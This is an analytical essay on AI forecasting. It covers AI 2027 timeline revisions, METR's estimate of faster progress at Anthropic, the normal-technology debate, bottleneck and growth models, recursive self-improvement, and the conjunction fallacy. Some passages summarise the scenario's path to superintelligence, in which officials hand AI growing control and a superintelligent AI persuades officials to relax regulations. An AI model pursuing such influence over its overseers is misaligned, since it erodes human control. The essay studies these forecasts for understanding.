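In the same update, the authors agreed on a shared assumption for their dates. Previously, some had forecast what would really happen, while others had assumed that nobody would hold AI back. They now all forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies slow AI down, the dates can no longer be shown to be wrong.

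Then, in November, all the authors moved to expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. The biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been, five months earlier than *AI 2027* predicted. Less than three months before, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this below 4%. Within a year, this measure had gone from furthest behind schedule to ahead of it, which is unusual. AI's effect on research may really have grown that quickly, but the evidence on how much AI speeds up research is also poor enough that estimates could swing widely.

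Most of the methods used to check the new date put the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about its own staff and models. An error in either source would affect several methods at once.

### What METR measured at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared the index's rate of increase since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025.

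| What METR estimated | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 not surprising |

The figure for all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Data from released models alone would also fit a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models in METR's data rule out such a one-time jump.

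METR's figures cover well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how they relate to AI's ability in the wider world. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, and people were still directing the research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, still considers the central finding significant because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

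METR measured a higher rate of progress over one year, but the extrapolation to superintelligence requires the rate to keep rising. If progress at Anthropic stays at twice the old rate, the next two years will bring four years' worth of progress. If the rate instead doubles each year, to four times the old rate next year and eight times the year after, they will bring twelve years' worth.

Cotra argues that AI must already be speeding up researchers by far more than a factor of two. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so if labour and computing power matter equally, software progress depends on the square root of labour. Doubling that progress therefore takes four times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find, which led Cotra to a rough figure of ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of twelve.

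How much of the acceleration comes from AI is also in dispute. METR guessed about 80%, and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not responsible. But companies also use computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had good reason to expand that as its researchers sped up. Tadepalli uses this model:

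software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

If AI doubles effective labour and the company also doubles its computing power for experiments, progress doubles, but AI's contribution to labour accounts for only 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the real acceleration is below 50%. The argument starts from what Anthropic had an incentive to do, so it shows that 80% could easily be too high but doesn't establish the true figure. If Tadepalli is right, further acceleration will depend more on the supply of chips.

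Other readers of METR's report were more cautious than the *AI 2027* team. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) also expects very rapid progress but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### Two earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo had published an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, as a blog post in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. It describes each year from 2022 to 2026. According to the *AI 2027* website, he correctly anticipated training runs that cost $100 million, models that reason step by step, and sweeping American controls on chip exports. Some of his predictions about technology were too cautious. He expected AI to match human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, but in 2022 a system from Meta was already beating most human players in an online league.

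The post did worse on social effects. Kokotajlo expected AI to make propaganda and censorship so effective that the internet would split into separate ideological territories, each with its own platforms and its own version of events. The internet hasn't split that completely, although people do argue on different platforms and campaigns do use AI. He could predict the models mostly by extending trends in computing power and investment, but his propaganda forecast also depended on how easily people change their minds, for which there was no comparable trend.

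*Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, is closer to an argument than a story. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used for training and the efficiency of algorithms were each growing about tenfold every two years, or about 10,000-fold combined over four years. Since the previous four years had taken AI from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4, Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

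The hardware predictions in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* have held up well so far. He expected the largest training cluster to have the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips in 2024, 1 million in 2026 and 10 million in 2028. The two Colossus sites in Memphis fit the first two figures, assuming that Colossus 2 grew as Epoch AI expected. The 2028 figure looks too high, because the largest site that Epoch AI listed for January 2028 was due to have the equivalent of only 3.7 million. It is too early to grade the essay's prediction that the US government will be running its own project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028.

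### Forecasters who weren't writing scenarios

A survey of forecasts for 2025, whose results Epoch AI later reviewed, is a useful comparison because its participants had no scenario to defend. They made mistakes similar to those in *AI 2027*. According to the AI Futures Project, they expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%, and they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress on that benchmark than occurred.

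Forecasters disagree much more about the long run. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (superforecasters are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments), which reports forecasts of when AI will outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. *AI 2027* gives similar AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

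Part of the gap comes from timing, since the institute polled its panel in April and May, months before METR's report. Part may come from the wording of the questions. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so the answers should have been much closer. But neither timing nor wording is likely to account for a gap of about twenty years. The forecasters who give late dates have repeatedly underestimated AI at mathematics, while progress has mostly been slower than *AI 2027* predicted, so past errors don't clearly favour either group.

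### From coding to superintelligence

A scenario's early accuracy supports its later steps only if people with rival views would have expected something different by now. People who expect AI to change society slowly also expected better models and rising revenue. Suppose someone gives the fast path in *AI 2027* a 20% chance, and thinks the coding agents of 2025 and 2026 were 80% likely if that path is right and 50% likely if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, seeing those agents should raise that 20% estimate to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.40), or about 29%.

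METR's result distinguishes better between the two views. If an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7 times in 2026 was 30% likely on the fast path and 5% likely otherwise, it would raise the chance of the fast path from 29% to about 71%. But if the true figure is closer to the 1.4 that METR found for all developers, and this was 40% likely on the fast path and 20% likely otherwise, the chance rises only to about 44%. These probabilities are invented, but they show how much the conclusion depends on the estimated acceleration, and Anthropic has kept the best evidence for that estimate secret.

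In the scenario, AI next moves from writing code to deciding what research is worth doing, and the evidence for this step is mixed. METR tested it in November and reported the results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were still improving exponentially on some kinds of work but were weaker on work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research judgement on tasks with answers that can be checked. Training works best on such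 tasks, so the results may be a poor guide to how well models can choose a research direction whose value takes a year to become clear.

Even if AI does take over AI research on schedule, most of what follows in *AI 2027* depends on people and governments. China has to steal the right model, a committee has to vote one way or the other, and officials have to hand an AI more and more control. How fast the wider economy could change is also disputed. Kokotajlo has called *AI 2027* more speculative than *What 2026 Looks Like*, because the earlier story mostly continued existing trends, while the later one enters a period with no trends to continue. In both stories, the predictions about politics and public opinion have been the least reliable so far, and *AI 2027* relies on them most after AI outperforms its human researchers.

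## Could advanced AI escape the limits that slowed earlier technologies?

The later chapters of *AI 2027* assume that very capable AI would overcome the obstacles that slowed electric motors and driverless cars. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of these obstacles would remain, because they lie in hospitals, courts and offices rather than in the technology. The 2026 review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes how quickly AI's abilities improve from how quickly they change the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept rapid improvement and still expect slow economic change, whereas the AI Futures Project expects AI to improve so much that the economy changes quickly too.

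### Safety in high-stakes work

Narayanan and Kapoor start with decisions in which a mistake can do serious harm. They compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of the systems used decades-old statistical methods with a few hand-picked variables, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. A major reason was safety, since nobody can test a complicated model in every situation where it will be used. For example, the hospital software company Epic had a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

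The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest adopters set the pace, not the most cautious. A hospital that buys a sepsis tool needs meetings, a contract, technicians and training sessions, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot without any of these. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

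Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that such figures mix risky uses with mundane ones. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The surveys behind the 76% and 12% figures must have reached different people or asked about different uses. In either case, the doctor still makes the decision and is liable for it.

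Bold adopters can determine how fast a technology spreads if they can act without others' consent or take business from cautious rivals. A start-up that writes software with AI can do both. A hospital that wanted to let AI treat patients unsupervised would need the consent of regulators and insurers, so its boldness would do little to speed adoption.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation, Cotra and Narayanan found that they had been asking different questions. Narayanan was asking how long AI would take to spread through the whole economy, including its most cautious professions. Cotra was asking where AI would first have drastic consequences, and pointed out that regulation doesn't hold back people who use it illegally. Slow adoption in medicine is therefore good evidence about when patients will benefit from AI, but not about when someone could use it to make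 a biological weapon.

### Learning from the real world

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that AI has to learn from use. In his slides for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan writes that learning from the internet is over and AI now needs to learn by doing. Much of what a company knows is a trade secret or has never been written down, as Second Thoughts explains in its account of the essay. Learning something new about a drug or an economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies limit. Each generation of AI products would then have to wait until people had used the previous one for a while, as happened with driverless cars.

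The AI Futures Project argues that needing so much real-world practice is a weakness of current AI rather than a permanent limit. Most teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional lessons, and some in 10 to 20 hours. An AI that learned as efficiently wouldn't need two decades of road tests. Cotra describes how companies might build one. A model that had practised 10 million times on video games might need only 10,000 examples of real legal work to become a lawyer, instead of 10 million.

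The comparison with teenagers leaves out the sixteen years they have already spent learning to see, move and guess what other people will do. But this arguably supports the AI Futures Project's argument, because a learner with enough general experience can pick up a dangerous skill quickly. It is not yet known whether training on games and code gives AI the right kind of general experience, and Narayanan agrees that if it did, this would count against his view.

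Even if an AI learned to drive instantly, its developers would still have to show that it was safe. American drivers are involved in about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was lower, a driverless fleet would have to cover about 250 million miles without a death. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, ten thousand cars would take six months to cover that distance, and a hundred cars would take 50 years. Faster learning removes much of the delay in development, but the time needed to prove safety depends on how many cars the public will accept before that proof exists.

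### Reorganising work

The last part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerns organisations, laws and habits. They repeatedly find that AI speeds up parts of a job that weren't causing delays, because earlier software had already made them quick. In law, competition can also cancel the gains. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many documents, each has more to read and neither is better off.

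The AI Futures Project thinks AI needs much less reorganisation than electric motors did, because it is general and in some ways resembles a person. A lawyer can consult it much as they would a paralegal. The survey evidence partly supports this. People started using AI quickly, but the average user still relies on it for only a few hours a week.

The project's stronger reply is that its scenario doesn't require most of the economy to adopt AI quickly. It depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use their own models and already do so. They could automate their research before slower adopters, such as the average law firm, had budgeted for the software. Once they had superintelligence, they could use it to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by persuading officials to relax regulations. Narayanan and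 Kapoor's essay leaves out military AI, so it doesn't directly address that part of the scenario.

They answer the rest by arguing that AI can't remove outside bottlenecks by improving its own technical design. For example, a model can't get a power line approved or a jury to agree by rewriting its own code. This argument is convincing for steps that need other people's consent or the passage of time, but less so where the bottleneck is itself mental work, such as a regulator's backlog of applications, which AI could help clear.

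AI might also speed up a bureaucracy by persuading officials to act faster. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they're right, an official who approves a permit sooner may not be acting against anyone's interests.

### How much one slow step matters

A simple formula shows how far the slow steps in a process limit the whole:

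speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time taken by the steps that AI speeds up, and s is how many times faster it makes them. Computer scientists call this formula Amdahl's law. If AI makes 80% of a process 100 times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / (0.2 + 0.008) ≈ 4.8 times faster.

| Share of the process that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI takes no time at all |
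|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

When AI does only part of a process, making it faster soon stops helping, but letting it do slightly more of the process can help a lot. Raising AI's share from 95% to 99% raises the maximum speed-up from 20 times to 100 times. Both camps can accept this arithmetic, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain unable to do a substantial part of most important processes, while the AI Futures Project expects that part to shrink to almost nothing.

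Suppose a drug programme takes ten years, three for discovery and seven for trials and approval. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the programme still takes 7.3 years. Halving the time for trials and approval instead would cut the total to 6.5 years.

Clinical trials are slow partly because many diseases progress slowly. In the main trial of lecanemab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, each patient took the drug or a placebo for 18 months because a shorter trial might have missed the drug's effect. AI can help find patients and prepare paperwork, but it could shorten those 18 months only if regulators accepted an earlier sign that the drug was working, such as a change in a blood test.

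Kapoor and colleagues ask in their November 2026 newsletter post what prevents companies from testing more drugs in computer simulations, and how regulators could change their procedures. The Covid-19 vaccines show how much people can speed up trials when they want to. Moderna designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it that December. Governments paid for factories in advance, and companies overlapped testing stages that normally run in sequence. The virus was also spreading so widely that researchers didn't have to wait long for enough participants to catch it. Few diseases offer those conditions, but bottlenecks outside the technology itself clearly don't always take decades to ease.

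The formula also leaves out how many drugs succeed. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market. If AI chose better candidates and only eight in ten failed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many medicines, although each one would take just as long.

### Weak links and explosive growth

Some economists apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. An economy has weak links if a shortage of one kind of work holds back everything else, however plentiful other work becomes. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* takes this view, arguing that AI's hardest problems limit its potential to transform the economy.

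How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. A standard equation for output is:

Y = [aX^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, X is the amount of work of the kind AI can do, and L is the amount of work that still needs people. The weight a reflects how important X is at the start. When σ is 1, the equation becomes Y = X^a L^(1 − a). In the table below, a is 0.8, X and L both start at 1, and AI multiplies X while L stays the same.

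| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output if AI multiplies X by 100 | Output if AI multiplies X by 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 times as high | 5.0 times as high |
| 1 | 40 times as high | 1,585 times as high |
| 2 | 67 times as high | 6,432 times as high |

If the elasticity is 0.5, the equation is the same as the bottleneck formula and output can rise at most fivefold, but if it is 1 or more, there is no ceiling. Two economists who agree about what AI can do could therefore still differ by a factor of a thousand on its effect on growth, because they assume different elasticities.

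Nobody knows what the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital would be in an economy full of advanced AI. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) notes that many arguments against explosive growth may need this elasticity to be lower than economists often estimate. But those estimates come from an economy in which machines couldn't do most office work, so they may be a poor guide. *GATE* (2025), a detailed growth model, uses a single fixed value, though substitution probably differs between jobs and will change as AI improves. It also omits regulations that could reserve some work, such as that of judges, for people.

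The case for explosive growth depends on AI letting companies buy more labour the way they buy more machines. In a standard growth model, doubling machines without adding workers raises output by only about a quarter. If AI can do the workers' jobs, a company can double both, which doubles output and pays for more machines and AI. If some of the AI does research, technology also improves and growth speeds up. *Explosive growth from AI automation* concludes that growth about ten times today's rate is about as likely as not by the end of this century, provided AI automates nearly everything.

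Even if output has a ceiling, growth toward it could cause upheaval. If output could rise only fivefold, an economy growing at 30% a year would reach the limit in a little over six years, but those years would change society more than any period of similar length in history. However, these models mostly show what an economy could produce once firms had adopted AI, and are much weaker evidence about how soon firms will adopt it.

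### Can AI research sustain its own acceleration?

AI companies might escape the slow pace of the wider economy if AI can improve itself fast enough. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in the number of researchers or the supply of computing power. Automating research isn't enough, because new ideas may get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. In simplified notation, their condition is:

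r × u × c > 1

The symbols have these meanings:

- r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level.
- u is the proportional increase in research effort from AI that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- c measures how far the index rises as algorithms become more efficient.

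Cunningham and colleagues estimate that r is about 1 and c is about 6.5. This value of c means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. For the product to exceed 1, u must be above 0.15, so AI that scores one point higher must make research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.7.

They then roughly estimate the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a Claude model from February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was unclear. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the 15% threshold.

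With the unrounded figure, the product of the three terms is 0.56. Suppose extra staff improve the algorithms by 10%. The resulting AI adds another 5.6%, which in turn adds 3.2%, and the total levels off near 23%. If the product were 1.1, each round of improvement would be bigger than the last. With a product of 0.56, the feedback loop can still more than double the pace of progress as long as companies keep adding researchers and chips. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its old rate therefore doesn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself.

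The result depends heavily on uncertain estimates. The fourfold gain is probably too high because it comes from employees' own estimates, but it is also an average over more than a year, and newer models may add more per point. The estimate of r matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold each year when all stages of development are counted. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the same 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

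Acceleration could also be temporary or confined to some abilities. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI makes one 100 times cheaper. By the bottleneck formula, training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt", which ends unless AI begins to improve the other process too. They also think AI progress is more likely to accelerate soon on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics, than across the economy.

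Only two participants in the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement altogether. But no historical precedent shows how it would go. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it could explode, taper out fairly quickly or do anything in between.

Narayanan and Kapoor have come to take the possibility of recursive self-improvement more seriously. In September 2025 they said the field was nowhere close to it, but admitted that if someone achieved it, they were more likely to be wrong about everything else. By November 2026, measuring it was the first item on the research agenda of STABL, the non-profit they were founding with Rishi Bommasani. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents do open-ended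 research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is good evidence that AI could not yet replace researchers, but it doesn't show how long that will remain true. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

### What both camps expected by 2029

In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors. It grew out of a workshop where members of both camps looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

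Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with Kokotajlo and Lifland that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people at virtually everything. They also agreed that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the results would not be normal. This is a limited concession by Narayanan and Kapoor, because they don't think a laboratory can build such a system without long experience of the real world. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-author Thomas Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033 respectively.

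Both camps thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but no one in either camp would have been very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They expected early 2029 to look basically like 2025. People would still do most jobs, and AI would "not be able to independently discover new science."

In mathematics, that last expectation failed within a year. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI (2026) describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, a research system at the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted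 Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026).

Finding a proof that experts had failed to find for decades is a discovery in any ordinary sense. A strict reader could still say that the AI didn't work independently, because people had posed the problems and built the systems that solved them. The proofs also don't show that AI can "discover new science" if that means choosing a worthwhile question, designing an experiment and interpreting the results. Both camps expected too little of AI here, so the error doesn't support one over the other. Kokotajlo and Lifland have in effect abandoned the shared expectation, since they now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone slows development.

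The proofs weaken one of Narayanan's supporting claims, that most tasks aren't like chess. His slides distinguish tasks like chess, where people are limited by how much they can compute, from tasks like medical research, where they lack knowledge of the world. Mathematical proof has turned out to be more like chess than either camp expected, and other kinds of abstract reasoning may be too, but medical research still requires patients. The proofs are also weak evidence about whether most people will still have their jobs in early 2029, and employment figures so far give no strong reason to doubt that they will.

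### What would count against each side

Narayanan told Cotra that several results would change his mind. One is an AI that learns a practical skill, such as driving or planning a wedding, mostly in a laboratory. Another is a general assistant that can reliably send emails and book flights as soon as someone switches it on. Even an assistant too slow and expensive to sell would impress him, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

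Cotra also asked Narayanan to imagine finding that AI had begun to lead teams, approve purchases and move large sums of money inside AI companies. He called this "really strong evidence" that would substantially change his views. Outsiders could see it only if companies disclosed far more about their internal use of AI. Both support such disclosure.

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis concerns AI's effects on society, so they don't count an impressive new model as evidence against it or a disappointing one as evidence for it. This is consistent, but it could make the thesis hard to refute until society has already changed. Their prediction about forecasting is easier to test. It would be wrong if AI became meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections.

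The AI Futures Project has given fewer tests of this kind, but its claims imply some. It expected people to soon spend much more time using AI, and so far the average user's hours have hardly grown. It also thought AI would probably be reliable at simple tasks within ten years, so if AI still couldn't be trusted to book a flight in late 2035, that would be strong evidence against its view. The most important test could come much sooner. If a company handed nearly all its research to AI and progress didn't speed up, the central mechanism of *AI 2027* would have failed.

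Even if AI progress did speed up, Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about the rest of the economy. Testing their view would require evidence from outside the AI companies, such as whether new drugs reached patients sooner and whether law firms and hospitals had begun to hand over whole jobs to AI.

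## Why do detailed stories seem more likely than they are?

Each extra event that a story requires can only lower the probability of the whole story or leave it unchanged. For example, the chance that AI takes over AI research in 2027 and that China also steals a leading model that February, as in *AI 2027*, can't be higher than the chance that AI takes over AI research in 2027, with or without a theft. This is the conjunction rule:

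P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Here P(A) is the probability of one event, and P(B given A) is the probability of a second event if the first happens. If A has a 40% chance and B would follow in half of those cases, the chance of both is 20%. Most people accept the rule when they see it stated, but many break it when an added detail makes a better story.

### Experiments with added detail

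In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a fictional woman called Linda to 142 students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy, and cared deeply about discrimination. The students had to choose whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five percent chose the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

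The error was hard to remove. When another group chose a statement to bet on for $10, 56% still picked the feminist bank teller. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the mistake. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people were judging how well each statement fitted the description instead of how probable it was.

People can make the same error when one detail seems to cause another. Of 115 students asked about a man chosen at random from a health survey, 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. The error rate fell to 29% when the detail about age concerned a different man. A detail is therefore more persuasive if it seems to explain the outcome, as events in a well-made plot usually do.

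Tversky and Kahneman told 96 students about a runner whose best time for the mile was 4:06. Nearly half thought he was more likely to run the second half-mile in under 1:55 and finish in under four minutes than to do either one. The essay *Burdensome Details* suggests that a plausible claim makes up for an implausible one, so that the two "average out". This can't be the full explanation, because an average would have fallen between the likelihoods of the two events.

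In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman also tested people's forecasts of events in 1983. They questioned 245 students in April and 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul in July, most of them professional analysts. Each person saw only one version of a question.

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people: 3.1% |
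| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the US and the Soviet Union suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and American consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

The forecasters rated the diplomatic break more than three times as likely when the question included an invasion. Since nobody saw both versions, no individual broke the conjunction rule. Poland had been under martial law since December 1981, and a Soviet invasion was an obvious worry for anyone who followed the news, so the forecasters probably knew about the danger but gave it too little weight until the question connected it to the outcome. Some may instead not have thought of an invasion until they read about it, in which case the first group overlooked a danger and the second group was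 right to give a higher number.

### How well the findings have held up

A large study has replicated the Linda result. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, asked 1,032 Americans how many of 100 people like Linda would fit a description. Those asked about bank tellers said 10 on average, while those asked about bank tellers and feminists said 19. Some critics had argued that people misread "and", but a clearer wording gave almost the same result. However, a fitting detail doesn't always make a description seem more likely. The effect disappeared when people were asked about James, a college dropout from a bohemian family. The average was 18 for Republicans and 15 for Republicans who were also artists.

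The error rate depends heavily on the conditions. In *On the conjunction fallacy in probability judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin (2010) gave the original Linda question to students in California, and 58% got it wrong. Removing the word "single" from the description cut that to 36%. When students were given the original description and offered $4 for a correct answer, 33% got it wrong. Among those who also discussed the question in groups of three, 10% did. Charness and colleagues concluded that the fallacy is of "no serious concern for economics."

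That conclusion goes too far. Payment nearly tripled the odds of a right answer in their experiment, but it raises them by only about 40% across all the studies that have tested it. Their students also saw both statements side by side, which makes the logic easier to notice. Someone who reads a scenario usually sees only the detailed version, as half the forecasters in Istanbul did. The benefit of discussion is more relevant to forecasting, because forecasters often work in teams.

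More recent experiments still find the fallacy. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) found that thinking aloud reduced adults' errors about people like Linda, but not their errors in a game where they could calculate the odds. Researchers have retested the Linda question far more often than the one about the Polish invasion, so the evidence about professional forecasters still comes mainly from one conference in 1982.

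### Imagining an event

Picturing an event can make it seem more likely, even without an argument that it will happen. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated Carter's chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Explaining the imagined event made no further difference in either experiment. Carroll interpreted these results to mean that people judge an event's likelihood partly by how easily they can picture it.

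Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found in 1982 that people who imagined being arrested or winning a contest came to think these events more likely to happen to them. They also visited homes in Arizona, where they described cable television to some residents and asked others to imagine themselves enjoying it. About 47% of those who imagined it later subscribed, compared with about 20% of the others. The effect on behaviour is large, but it is weak evidence about forecasting, because imagining cable television may have made people want it.

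Later work supports the basic effect, mostly when people imagine their own futures. Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023), in *Repeated simulation increases belief in the future occurrence of uncertain events*, found that imagining an uncertain event several times made people more confident that it would happen. According to *Imagine Before You Decide* (2025), people are also more likely to choose an option they have imagined, but it is unclear whether this holds when they imagine several options or other people's futures. Readers of AI scenarios usually imagine other people's futures, so these results may not apply to them.

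### Absorption in a story

In 2000, Green and Brock studied how being absorbed in a story, which they called "transportation", affects readers. In several of their experiments, people read about a psychiatric patient who kills a little girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed readers were, the more their beliefs matched the story, for instance about how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. Absorbed readers also noticed fewer parts of the text that seemed false. Telling readers that the story was fiction generally made no difference.

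People who already agree with a story may find it more absorbing, which could explain part of the correlation. In the last experiment, however, Green and Brock gave some readers instructions that made them less absorbed, and those readers' beliefs moved less. A 2016 meta-analysis by Braddock and Dillard found that stories do shift beliefs, but only slightly on average, with a correlation of about 0.17. These studies mostly measured opinions about society, not estimates of what will happen. Still, they give some reason to doubt that calling a scenario "only one possible future" will stop it from influencing readers.

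### Multiplying the steps

The usual way to check a persuasive story is to estimate the probability of each step and multiply. If a story needs ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance of all ten happening is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Many readers would expect a much higher number because every step seems likely.

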